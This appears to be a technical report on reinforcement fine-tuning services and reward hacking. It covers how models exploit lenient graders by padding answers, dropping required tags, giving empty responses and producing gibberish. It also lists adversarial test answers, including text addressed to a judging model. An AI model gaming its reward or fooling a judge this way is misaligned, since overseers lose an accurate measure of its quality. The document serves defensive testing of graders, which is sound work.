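| Reading outputs | Representative prompts before deployment | Throughout training | Read answers, especially where reward and evaluation disagree | No advice | 5 to 10 random rollouts every few epochs |
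| Named warning signs | High grader scores, poor expert scores | Scores rise while visible quality falls | Reward rises while human ratings stall; answers balloon | None | Reward crashes; identical answers |
| Early stopping | Customer can pause or cancel | Start with few passes | Automatic on Bedrock | Deploys last checkpoint | Automatic if an epoch brings no improvement |
| Remedy | Stricter grader, in the medical tutorial | Partial credit, required steps, deterministic grading | Revise the reward, tighten parsing, penalize length | No advice | Last good checkpoint and a better evaluator |

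Amazon gives the strongest guidance on independent evaluation. Only Fireworks explicitly asks for known-bad outputs, but it does so as a fix for low rewards, not as a routine step before training.

### Do multi-part rewards prevent exploitation?

Microsoft recommends giving separate credit for outcome, tool use and safety to reduce reward hacking. In a post about running graders on Lambda, its service for executing customers' code, AWS calls a single score "too easily hacked" and also recommends scoring several qualities, such as correctness, faithfulness to the input, safety, formatting and conciseness. But in its SageMaker post, AWS warns that every added component, weight or formatting bonus gives the agent another way to raise its score without solving the task.

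Training still usually uses a single number, so the way the customer combines the parts matters. Adding them has the same weakness as adding Microsoft's three scores. If the five qualities in the Lambda post each had a weight of 0.2, an answer that was wrong and unfaithful but safe, tidy and short would score 0.6, whereas it would score 0 on correctness alone.

Multiplying the scores, which Microsoft also allows, avoids this. If each component c lies between 0 and 1, then for any reward r that isn't negative,

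r × c ≤ r

so multiplying by another component can't raise any answer's reward. The wrong but tidy answer gets 0. An extra check can still do damage by marking down good answers, but it can't pay for bad ones.

The drawback is a weaker training signal when success is rare. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* gives eight rollouts per prompt as SageMaker's default. If each succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is

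1 − (1 − q)⁸

This is about 8% when q is 1%, 34% when q is 5%, and 83% when q is 20%. A bonus that depends on success will therefore rarely appear for a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

AWS's Nova Forge project shows both sides of this trade-off. It aimed to teach a model to ask questions before writing code. The model received a vague programming request, and a simulated user revealed the missing details only when asked. At each turn the model could ask a question or submit code, which had to pass hidden tests.

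The first version rewarded shorter conversations and gave the model a bonus for asking, but only if its final code also passed. The code passed so rarely that the model almost never received the bonus. The model settled on guessing at the first turn, its rollouts became alike, and learning stopped.

AWS then rewarded asking questions separately. Correct code added up to 1.0 to the score, and asking at the first turn before submitting code added 0.6. Guessing immediately subtracted 0.4, and repetition carried a smaller penalty. Under these weights, a model that asks first and passes every test scores 1.6. A model that asks first and then submits code that fails every test scores 0.6, the same as one that writes perfect code without asking. The reward for asking, as AWS defines it, doesn't depend on whether the question was useful.

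The share of rollouts with clarifying questions rose from about 34% to 96%, but code correctness barely changed. This was the run in which every rollout got the same correctness score, so asking earned a full point more than guessing, whatever the code did. The separate bonus restored a learning signal, but it also let the total reward rise without better programs.

The case is weaker evidence against gating (making one reward depend on another) than AWS suggests. AWS blames the first collapse partly on hard tasks, but a correctness score that wasn't working would also have made the bonus unattainable, and AWS doesn't report when that fault began. Whatever caused the first collapse, the problem with rewarding short conversations remains.

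To find reward components that aren't affecting training, AWS recommends measuring how much each one varies among rollouts for the same prompt. The model learns nothing from a component with almost no variation, regardless of its weight. AWS also advises sorting transcripts by the suspect component instead of total reward, and removing a component to see whether anything changes. These checks are good at finding components that do nothing, but a component the model is exploiting can vary normally while the exploit spreads.

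Microsoft's advice therefore holds when the extra parts are real requirements and an answer that fails one loses most or all of its reward. This works best once the model succeeds fairly often. AWS's warning applies when the parts' scores are added together and a bad answer can satisfy enough of them to score about as well as a good one. If success is so rare that training needs partial credit to get started, that credit should be too small to outweigh the reward for the outcome, and AWS suggests reducing it once the model earns it almost every time.

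AWS's reward for SOP-Bench comes close to this. The score is the share of six answer fields that are right, minus 0.1 if there is no readable answer. Each correct field adds about 0.17, more than the formatting penalty takes away. Partial credit can still reward guessing. If each field were "success" 90% of the time, a model that always wrote "success" would average 0.9, but it would get all six fields right only 53% of the time, assuming the fields vary independently. AWS's external evaluation requires every field to match, so it would reveal this gap.

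### How forgiving should the answer parser be?

A grader often has to find the answer in a longer response before comparing it with the reference. AWS recommends flexible parsing for this in two posts. The Bedrock post explains that models write numbers in different ways, with commas, currency symbols or surrounding text, and that a math grader shouldn't mark "$990" wrong when the reference is "990". The Lambda post recommends using several parsing strategies to handle different formats. But the SageMaker post describes a grader that was too flexible. It accepted an answer tag that the benchmark didn't read, the model learned to drop the required tag, and reward rose while the external evaluation score fell.

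The sample code in the Lambda post shows how this can happen. It grades a response that labels the sentiment of a text. It first looks for the label in a marked box and, if there is no box, searches the whole response for "positive", "negative" and "neutral", in that order. It therefore reads "This isn't positive, it's negative" as "positive", and wrongly gives it full marks if the reference is "positive" and none if the reference is "negative".

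Even when the fallback reads the label correctly, it gives an unboxed answer the same reward as a boxed one. Training then doesn't favor boxed answers, and if the customer's software reads only the box, the model can become less useful without losing reward.

The same post recommends giving some credit for proper structure even when the answer is wrong. The sample code sets this credit to zero, but a customer who raised it would be rewarding any wrong label the code could find, including a stray "neutral" in an unstructured paragraph. A second sample, for numerical answers, falls back on the last number in the response, so it would extract 5 from "She earns $990 in 5 days".

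Customers can settle the conflict by comparing the answers the training parser counts as correct with the answers their finished system could use. The parser may reward answers the system can't use, or fail to reward answers it could. Each fallback tends to reduce the second error and increase the first.

The grader should therefore allow differences that don't matter in use. For example, it should strip dollar signs if the production software does. It should be strict about anything the software depends on, such as a tag or a field name. The simplest way to do both is to use the production parser inside the grader.

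This can fail at the start of training if the untrained model rarely produces the required format, because nearly every answer would score zero. The customer should first try a clearer prompt or some supervised examples. If a fallback is still necessary, it should give a correct answer a lower score than the proper format would, perhaps 0.5 instead of 1, so that switching to the proper format increases the model's reward.

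Before training, the customer can run the strict and forgiving parsers on the same baseline answers and read the ones where they disagree. During training, the grader can record which parser found each answer. If the share of answers that only the forgiving parser could find climbs from 2% to 20%, the model is following the required format less often, even if the reward is still rising.

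## Why reward can rise while quality falls

A lenient parser or generous rubric does no harm until the model produces answers that the grader scores too highly. Training keeps changing the model's answers based only on their scores, so a rare answer that exploits the grader can receive stronger reinforcement than any honest answer to the same prompt. A training run also samples enough answers to reveal exploits that a customer's own tests would miss.

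### How one exploit outweighs seven honest answers

Several services, including AWS's Bedrock and Predibase, train with GRPO, the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. OpenAI describes its own method as "policy-gradient updates", a broader family that includes GRPO. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

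advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group is the set of answers to one prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Seven are honest and score 0.6, and one exploits the grader and scores 1.0. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.132. The exploit's advantage is 0.35 / 0.132, or about +2.65, and each honest answer's is −0.05 / 0.132, or about −0.38. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy updates, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

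When the honest answers all have the same score, the size of the exploit's lead doesn't affect its advantage. If the exploit scored 0.61 instead of 1.0, its advantage would still be +2.65, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion to the gap. Honest answers rarely tie exactly, and variation among them reduces the advantage from a small lead. Still, a customer can't assume that a judge that overrates an answer only slightly will have only a slight effect on training.

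The push also changes as the exploit spreads:

| Exploits among eight answers | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None left |

When seven of the eight answers use the exploit, the update mostly penalizes the one that doesn't. Once all eight use it, their scores tie, so training won't undo the exploit.

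GRPO is working as designed here. It would give the same +2.65 to an honest answer that was better than the other seven, which is how it improves a model. An exploit also has to score above its group's average to be reinforced, so vague answers to the security questionnaire are reinforced mainly on prompts that are hard for the model.

### Why training finds what small tests miss

AWS's defaults for multi-turn training on SageMaker are 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, which gives 1,024 rollouts per step and 51,200 over 50 steps. If the untrained model produces some exploit once in 10,000 answers, the exploit will appear about five times in those 50 steps, and the chance of it appearing at least once is over 99%. A customer who read 200 answers from the untrained model would have a 2% chance of seeing it. With a tenth as many rollouts, the chance of the exploit appearing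 at least once during training falls to about 40%.

Five appearances don't guarantee that the model will adopt the exploit. GRPO limits how far one update can move the model, and other updates may counteract that change. But the estimate assumes the exploit appears at a constant rate, and each rewarded appearance tends to raise that rate.

Experiments with known grader flaws give some idea of when exploitation begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO against a judge that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never exploited the other two, a bonus for blessing phrases in an instruction-following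 task and one for a set format in health answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that those features were too rare in these settings for the model to find them in time. All six exploits began after the first 30 or so steps, the period in which AWS could identify most failures in its own agent runs.

Apart from the effect of rarity, exploitation began earlier when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, probably because training reinforced the feature along with those answers. Six runs are too few to say how strong this relationship is. If it holds, offline tests will have trouble catching the exploits that spread fastest, because those exploits first appear in answers a reader would approve.

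### The overoptimization curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known attempt to measure how optimizing against an imperfect reward affects quality. It studies reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimized answers against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

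One of their two ways of optimizing was best-of-n sampling, the simplest model of optimization pressure. The language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. No weights change, and a larger n means more pressure. Take the exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers, and suppose it outscores every honest answer. Best-of-n would pick it 0.16% of the time at n = 16, about 10% at n = 1,000 and over 99% at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Selection alone can turn a freak answer into the usual one. (Customers can also use best-of-n as a practical test of a grader before training.)

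To put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far each moved the model's answer probabilities from their starting point. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. They defined distance as its square root, d = √KL, and found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

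best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α stands for how much real quality the early optimization buys, and β for how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Both are fitted to data and differ between the methods. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which true quality peaks:

best-of-n: d = α / 2β

reinforcement learning: d = exp(α/β − 1)

With invented values of α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, the quality of best-of-n answers peaks at d = 1.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 25 answers. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the chosen answers are no better than the model's first attempts, even though the proxy's score generally keeps rising.

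Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to systematic error. Optimization moves the answers away from the kind the proxy learned from, until its scores no longer track quality. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random error in a grader isn't enough to produce the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high scores would still select better answers, only less efficiently. If the noise varied as much as the quality, for example, half of each gain in score would be a gain in quality.

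Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, held up better under optimization. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so the same KL distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both. The paper also advises caution in extrapolating, since its models weren't capable enough to actively manipulate a proxy. Today's models are much more capable than the GPT-3-era ones it tested.

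### What later work confirms and changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons behind the proxy and a KL divergence of K, they show that the attainable gain grows roughly as

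√min(log M, K)

Once K passes log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks making quality worse. In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. If the result is taken at face value, that 500-fold increase in data raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The fit was close, but for the smallest proxy a plain log M did about as well. The experiments also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers rather than training a model. A typical hosted grader has no M, because a customer's string match isn't trained on comparisons and a judging model with a written rubric learned its preferences elsewhere.

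For graders that pass or fail an answer, such as code that runs tests, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward and correctness part. Let p be the share of answers the grader accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, but only p(1 − q) of the answers are correct. If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 45%, reward gains 20 points and correctness falls from 48% to 44%. In general, correctness falls whenever

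p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Two effects change q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. First, wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to this share, so q tends to grow faster as it gets larger. Second, learning from correct answers can raise or lower q. If exploits show even more of whatever distinguishes correct answers from rejected ones, which might be a confident tone, then learning to be correct also pushes the model toward exploiting.

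In this analysis, when correctness peaks depends on how many of the model's accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a toy simulation, correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%. At 30% it rose and then fell, as in Gao's curves, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. So correctness may not peak within a run, or the best checkpoint may be the untrained model.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose earlier digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The experiment was designed to produce this failure, since exploits made up 30% of the examples the model was trained on before GRPO. It is good evidence that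 reward can be nearly perfect while the model fails the task, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The theory also assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer, which real test suites sometimes do.

Experiments with rubric graders are more realistic. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from that judge kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a model can be optimized further against a better proxy before quality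 falls.

The weak judge looked more reliable before training. On medical answers from the untrained model, it wrongly credited about 10% of the rubric's criteria, according to a majority of three stronger judges. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The two figures have different denominators, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. AWS's check of a judge's agreement with human raters would also miss errors that emerge during training if customers run it only beforehand.

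A stronger judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Why a customer can't calculate the peak

These results make a peak likely for an imperfect grader, but they don't show where it lies for a particular one. Fitting α and β requires measuring true quality at several checkpoints, and a customer with those measurements could just pick the best checkpoint. Guessing the values is unreliable because the peak for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to them. With α = 0.75, raising β from 0.25 to 0.30 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 4.5, and the KL divergence at the peak from about 55 to 20. The customer may not even know how far the run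 has gone, since AWS's list of key training metrics for Nova doesn't include KL divergence.

More logging of the same kind wouldn't reveal whether the model is exploiting the grader. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of prompts, answers, grades and weights looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are exploits, because correctness never enters the training process. The proof doesn't rule out detection by a person who reads the answers and knows the task, because that person brings in new information. Stopping rules built on this theory also need information from outside the training process.

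Some services let customers set a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the model moves away from its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, and AWS's *RFT*, a guide to SageMaker, allows weights from 0 to 0.1. AWS's sample recipe for Nova sets the weight to zero. The recipe is a template that runs for only two steps, but a customer who copies it and raises the step count will train with nothing to keep the model near its starting point. The recipe's clipping setting limits each update, but not how far the model moves in total.

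Setting the penalty weight to zero is defensible. Gao and colleagues did so in most of their runs, after finding that the penalty worked much like stopping early. It didn't improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this might depend on other settings. A modest penalty also may not restrain a strong exploit. Under the reweighting formula that Aouad and colleagues use, an ideal optimizer with penalty weight c multiplies the odds of an exploit against an honest answer by e^(gap/c), where the gap is the difference in their scores. For a gap of 0.4 and a weight of 0.04, the multiplier is about 22,000, enough to raise an exploit from one in 10,000 answers to more than two-thirds of them. A weight of 0.1 would hold it to about 0.5%. But GRPO weighs the penalty against advantages instead of raw rewards, and in the eight-answer example the gap between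 advantages is about 3. On prompts like that one, even the top of SageMaker's range would do little to stop the exploit if training ran long enough.

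## Testing a grader with bad and adversarial responses before training

Before paying for a training run, customers can find many of a grader's faults by having it score answers whose quality they already know. This test can reveal false passes (bad answers that score high) and false fails (good answers that score low).

The providers recommend parts of this test. OpenAI suggests building a small eval for the judging model from task prompts, model and expert answers, and the grade each answer should get. AWS's *实现奖励功能* ("Implementing reward functions") tells customers to confirm locally that the reward function scores sample inputs correctly. Neither lists which bad answers to include, although those are the ones that reveal exploits.

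### The procedure

1. Choose about 20 prompts that cover every label and include some the untrained model usually gets wrong.
2. For each prompt, collect two correct answers in different words, one or two nearly correct ones, several known-bad ones and several adversarial ones. A nearly correct answer has one fault that matters, such as the wrong encryption standard. An adversarial answer is one that somebody has written to score high while being wrong.
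3. Before running the grader, have someone who knows the task mark which answers should pass and rank the answers to each prompt.
4. Score every answer five times, using the same grader, judging model and settings as the training run.
5. Count false passes and false fails separately for each kind of answer.
6. Check, prompt by prompt, that every good answer outscores every bad one.
7. Repair the grader, rerun the whole set and repeat. Keep a few prompts out of the repair work, and use them to test the final version.

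Repeated scoring matters when the grader is a model, because it can give the same answer different scores. A bad answer that scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 averages 0.2, so training would favour it on a hard prompt where honest answers average 0.1. A deterministic code grader needs only one run per answer.

An overall error rate can hide an exploit, just as a judge's average agreement with human raters can. If a grader passes 18 of 20 padded answers and none of the other 140 bad ones, its overall false-pass rate is only 11%.

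False fails often come from the reference data. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes a dataset in which 197 of 4,822 items spell a province "paktya" and the rest spell it "paktia". An exact-match grader would penalize a model for using the usual spelling on those 197 items. False fails also make exploits easier to learn, because they lower the scores of correct answers, which an exploit has to beat.

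The ranking check catches errors that a pass mark misses. Suppose the pass mark is 0.75, a concise correct answer scores 0.8, and the same answer with three unnecessary sentences scores 0.9. Both answers pass, as they should, but training would still favour the longer one. OpenAI recommends checking that when experts rank three answers, the grader's scores put them in the same order. AWS similarly tells Bedrock customers to give the best answer "a clearly higher score".

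A short script can score the whole set of test answers with OpenAI's "run" endpoint, which takes a grader, the reference fields from one data row and one test answer, and returns the score. The "validate" endpoint checks only the grader's configuration. Customers who can't use these tools can call the judging model directly, as OpenAI's medical tutorial does, but their script should then handle errors as the service does. OpenAI clips a judging model's score to the declared range, and gives 0 when the judge's output isn't a number or the customer's code crashes.

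### Bad answers worth including

The examples below use the security questionnaire and the question "Do you have a dedicated security team?"

| Kind of bad answer | Example | Graders most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No text, or a single colon | Judging models |
| Constant | "Yes. We take security seriously," for every question | Any grader, if one label is common |
| Off-topic | An accurate account of the password policy | Judges that reward fluent, factual text |
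| Keyword-filled | "SOC 2, AES-256, access control, security team" | Similarity scores and "contains" checks |
| Padded | The right sentence, then five more claims about policy | Rubrics that add up points |
| Right format, wrong content | A well-formed answer with the wrong label | Graders that give credit for format |
| Several answers at once | "Yes, no or needs review, depending on the service" | "Contains" checks and keyword searches |
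| Text addressed to the judge | A note that an expert has already approved the answer | Judging models |

The constant answer is worth running on the whole training file instead of just 20 prompts. If its average reward is close to the untrained model's, the model could raise its reward by ignoring the question. The same check works for any other fixed text, including an empty answer.

Customers should test several versions of text addressed to the judge, because sample code often gives little protection against it. AWS's sample code inserts the model's answer directly into the judge's prompt after the words "Response A", without instructing the judge to ignore commands inside it. When the reference contains both a label and an explanation, as in the questionnaire, the code passes the judge only the explanation. Customers should therefore also test a response that has a good explanation but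 the wrong label.

The set also needs some answers that might break the grader, such as very long text or unusual characters, because published advice varies on how to score an answer when the grader fails. AWS's code in the Lambda post gives 0 when the judge fails. HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, a repost of AWS guidance, recommends a neutral 0.5 so that one error doesn't stop a whole training step. A neutral score is reasonable for a network fault, but answers that reliably break the judge would get 0.5 each time, which may be more than an honest attempt gets on a hard prompt. A safer approach is to retry after network faults and give 0 to answers that the grader can't process.

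### Reading the untrained model's best-scoring answers

Hand-written bad answers tend to cover only the failures their writers can already imagine. A stronger test is to sample many answers from the model before fine-tuning, score them all and read the highest-scoring ones. This use of best-of-n sampling shows roughly what training would reinforce first.

For example, a customer could sample 20 answers to each of 50 prompts and read the 50 highest-scoring answers of the 1,000. If an exploit appears in 0.5% of answers and scores above nearly all answers without it, about five of those 50 should contain it. Fifty answers chosen at random would have only a 22% chance of including one or more examples. AWS customers can get the scores from an evaluation job, which runs the reward function and writes out one result per sample, according to AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results*.

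The highest-scoring answer to each hard prompt is also worth reading, because GRPO strongly reinforces an answer that scores well above the rest of its group. That answer may be the only correct one, or it may be a wrong one that the grader mistakenly scored highly.

A pass/fail grader may give hundreds of answers the same top score. The customer can then read the shortest and longest passing answers, and those that a second grader rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated graders, reports that answers on which graders disagreed were mostly wrong, so disagreement is a good way to choose which answers to read.

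### A worked example: Amazon's sentiment grader

The sentiment grader in Gupta's April 2026 AWS post, *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda for Amazon Nova*, is short enough to test by hand. When a response has no marked box, the grader takes the first label that its keyword search finds, and it checks for "positive" first.

The table compares AWS's code with two possible repairs. The first repair accepts an unboxed answer only if exactly one of the three labels appears in it. The second accepts only a boxed label or a response that contains only a label.

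| Answer | Reference | Should pass? | AWS's code | One label only | Box or label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that mentions "positive", then a boxed "negative" | negative | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Negative" | negative | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "This isn't positive, it's negative" | negative | Yes | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| "This is not positive" | positive | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
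| "Positive, negative or neutral" | positive | No | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| "The company aims to be carbon neutral", copied from the prompt | neutral | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| A boxed "positive" | negative | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Empty | neutral | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |

AWS's code passes three of the five bad answers and fails one of the three good ones. The first repair rejects the answer that lists every label but still passes "This is not positive" and the copied sentence. A customer who tested that repair only on the answer that prompted it would think the grader was fixed. The second repair rejects all five bad answers but still fails one correct answer written as a sentence, which is acceptable if the prompt asks for the label alone.

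A false pass in this table may not raise a model's average reward. An unboxed answer that mentions "positive" scores 1 only when the reference is "positive", so it scores no higher on average than always answering "positive". If 40% of the references are positive, it averages 0.4, and a model that is right 70% of the time would lose reward by switching to it. If 80% are positive, the same model would gain reward. The customer should therefore check the label balance before deciding how urgent the fault is.

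It is safer to copy this code from AWS's own page, because reposts can lose characters. In HKU SPACE's copy of the AWS post, the pattern for finding the box has one backslash where Python needs two. The pattern therefore never matches a box, and the grader uses the keyword search for boxed answers too. The first row of the table would expose the problem, because the keyword search would find "positive" in the reasoning and the grader would fail a correct answer.

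### How OpenAI tested its medical grader

OpenAI's medical tutorial describes the clearest published case of a grader that was tested and still failed in training. OpenAI began with a string grader that gave 85% of the weight to word similarity and 15% to an exact match. The similarity measure gives full marks to any answer containing all the reference's words, whatever else it says, so a long list of diagnoses that included the right one would have scored 0.85. But the reward stagnated in the first run, which shows that training doesn't always exploit a grader's loophole.

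OpenAI then switched to GPT-4.1 as a judging model. OpenAI had already sampled 300 answers from the untrained o4-mini, three for each of 100 training prompts, and it tested the judge on a subset of the untrained model's answers. Another model, o3, stood in for medical experts and checked whether better answers received higher scores. OpenAI revised the judge's instructions until the judge and o3 agreed. It says medical experts should do this checking in production.

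The grader passed this test, but training then produced the padded answers described earlier. The test answers came from a model that hadn't yet learned to pad, so they may have contained little or no padding. Adding one known-bad, padded answer to the test could have fixed that. For a case where the reference was "aspirin", for example, the trained model wrote a phrase that began with chewable aspirin, gave a dose and added nitroglycerin. A ranking check would have shown whether the grader scored plain "aspirin" higher than that phrase.

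The rubric gave a reason to doubt it, because an exact match earned only 0.15 of a possible 1.0. The correct phrase alone got full marks only if the judge also counted it under the other three headings.

To repair the grader, OpenAI used answers from the untrained model and padded answers from the failed run. The new rubric sorted answers into six levels of clinical similarity and gave wording only 10% of the weight. An exact answer now scores 1.0, while a padded one loses part of the wording score even if the judge puts it in the top level. This fixes the ranking, but some wordiness returned in training, and the final model used about four times as many reasoning tokens as the original.

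Another round of testing on the repaired grader, with each worked example in its instructions checked by hand, would have caught two errors. One example awards 0.825 to "riboflavin deficiency" when the reference is "riboflavin", treating a lack of the vitamin as nearly equivalent to the vitamin. The pass mark is 0.75, so the example teaches the judge to pass a wrong answer. Another example gives "pancreatitis" 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis", but the formula subtracts 0.05 for leaving out "acute", so the score should be 0.793.

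OpenAI's final review shows how easily scores from different graders get mixed up. OpenAI concludes from a few of the final model's answers that the grader gives longer answers lower scores. But the scores printed beside those answers match the original string grader. The new judge was instructed to round to three decimals, but one printed score is 0.5037037037037037, exactly what the string formula gives for that answer. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how the new judge treats length.

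The headline gain of about five points comes from the new judge's scores and was consistent across runs. In three runs on the same 100 test cases, the trained model's lowest average was 0.713 and the original model's highest was 0.676. However, the untrained o3's average ranged from 0.649 to 0.714 over its three runs, so a customer who compared single runs could mistake ordinary variation for a gain of that size.

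### How often trivial text fools judging models

Several experiments show why it's important to test the empty row in the table of bad answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in several languages. The researchers gave each judge the question and the correct reference answer, and had it check whether the response matched the reference. The table gives the share of these empty responses that judges accepted on one of the study's five sets of reasoning questions, which covers a mix of subjects.

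| Judge | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These models are old by late 2026, but customers may still be using some of them as graders, since OpenAI lists GPT-4o and o1 as supported judges. The rates also depend on the task. GPT-4o accepted a blank space 9.4% of the time on the mixed subjects and 25.5% of the time on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, so a published rate can't replace a test on the customer's own prompts.

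Larger judges weren't reliably safer. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted far more empty answers than the 7-billion-parameter one. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote among several verdicts didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it and then compares its own answer with the reference. But a judge without the question can't tell whether an answer addresses it, so this fix suits short factual answers better than explanations.

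Zhao and colleagues found the problem because it ruined a training run. The model learned to write only openers such as "Solution", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar collapse in GRPO training on mathematics problems. By step 167 the model was writing gibberish, and from step 169 it produced empty answers that earned full reward. In one case the judge made up a final answer of 120 and attributed it to the gibberish.

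Both teams made their judges more robust. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentence of each of 20,000 model answers, labelled these sentences wrong and added them to the judges' training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses, which the researchers had kept out of the new data. The smaller judge also agreed closely with human raters on ordinary answers. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, a hardened judge cut the average number of false passes in a training run from 655 to 42.

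Most customers won't train their own judge, but they can use the same method in their tests by cutting real answers off after the first sentence and checking that the shortened answers fail. They can also add a simple rule that runs before the judge and gives 0 to any answer with no words or no label. The structured-extraction example uses this kind of rule for output that software can't parse.

Deliberate attacks fool judges more often than accidental ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attack that searched for short strings each judge was likely to accept. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which the review calls an upper bound. When the attackers appended more realistic text, they fooled judges based on Llama 27.5% to 58% of the time and those based on Qwen and Gemma at most 23% of the time. These lower rates are probably closer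 to what a model would stumble on in training, although training also searches for whatever the judge accepts.

A judge that resists these tricks may also reject correct answers. The same review cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model for scoring mathematical answers, which passed only 2% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. A customer who tested it only on bad answers would miss this flaw.

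### What a clean result doesn't prove

If a grader passes no bad answers in a test, that result applies only to the kinds of answer tested. Even with zero false passes among 20 padded answers, the true false-pass rate for such answers could still be above 10%, and a training run samples far more answers than any test. Training also changes the kinds of answer the model gives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a model began, on its own, to fool its grader with empty symbols and gibberish during training. The researchers built a wider set of attacks around those two only afterward.

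A grader can rank normal answers well on a public benchmark and still give its highest scores to text that no test author would think to write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The paper used two methods to train a second model to find high-scoring text. The gibberish they produced averaged scores of 33.6 and 43.8, while reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5. An ordinary RFT job wouldn't search in the same way, because the attack scrambled the link between the attacking model's words and the text that the reward model received.

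Testing misses some grader errors because the test's author makes the same ones. If the person who marks the answers doesn't know that the company changed its encryption standard last year, the answer key will have the same wrong answer as the grader. Even a hardened judge makes errors that are hard to spot. The few false passes that remained in *AdvJudge-Zero* were coherent mathematics containing a mistake, such as an angle placed in the wrong quadrant, that a reader would notice only by checking the working.

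OpenAI recommends following the offline test with a small training run to look for reward hacking before scaling up. Its own experience supports this, since the padding appeared only in training. The customer should add any exploit found in the small run to the test set as a known-bad answer, then rescore the whole set before starting the full run.

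## Warning signs in training curves

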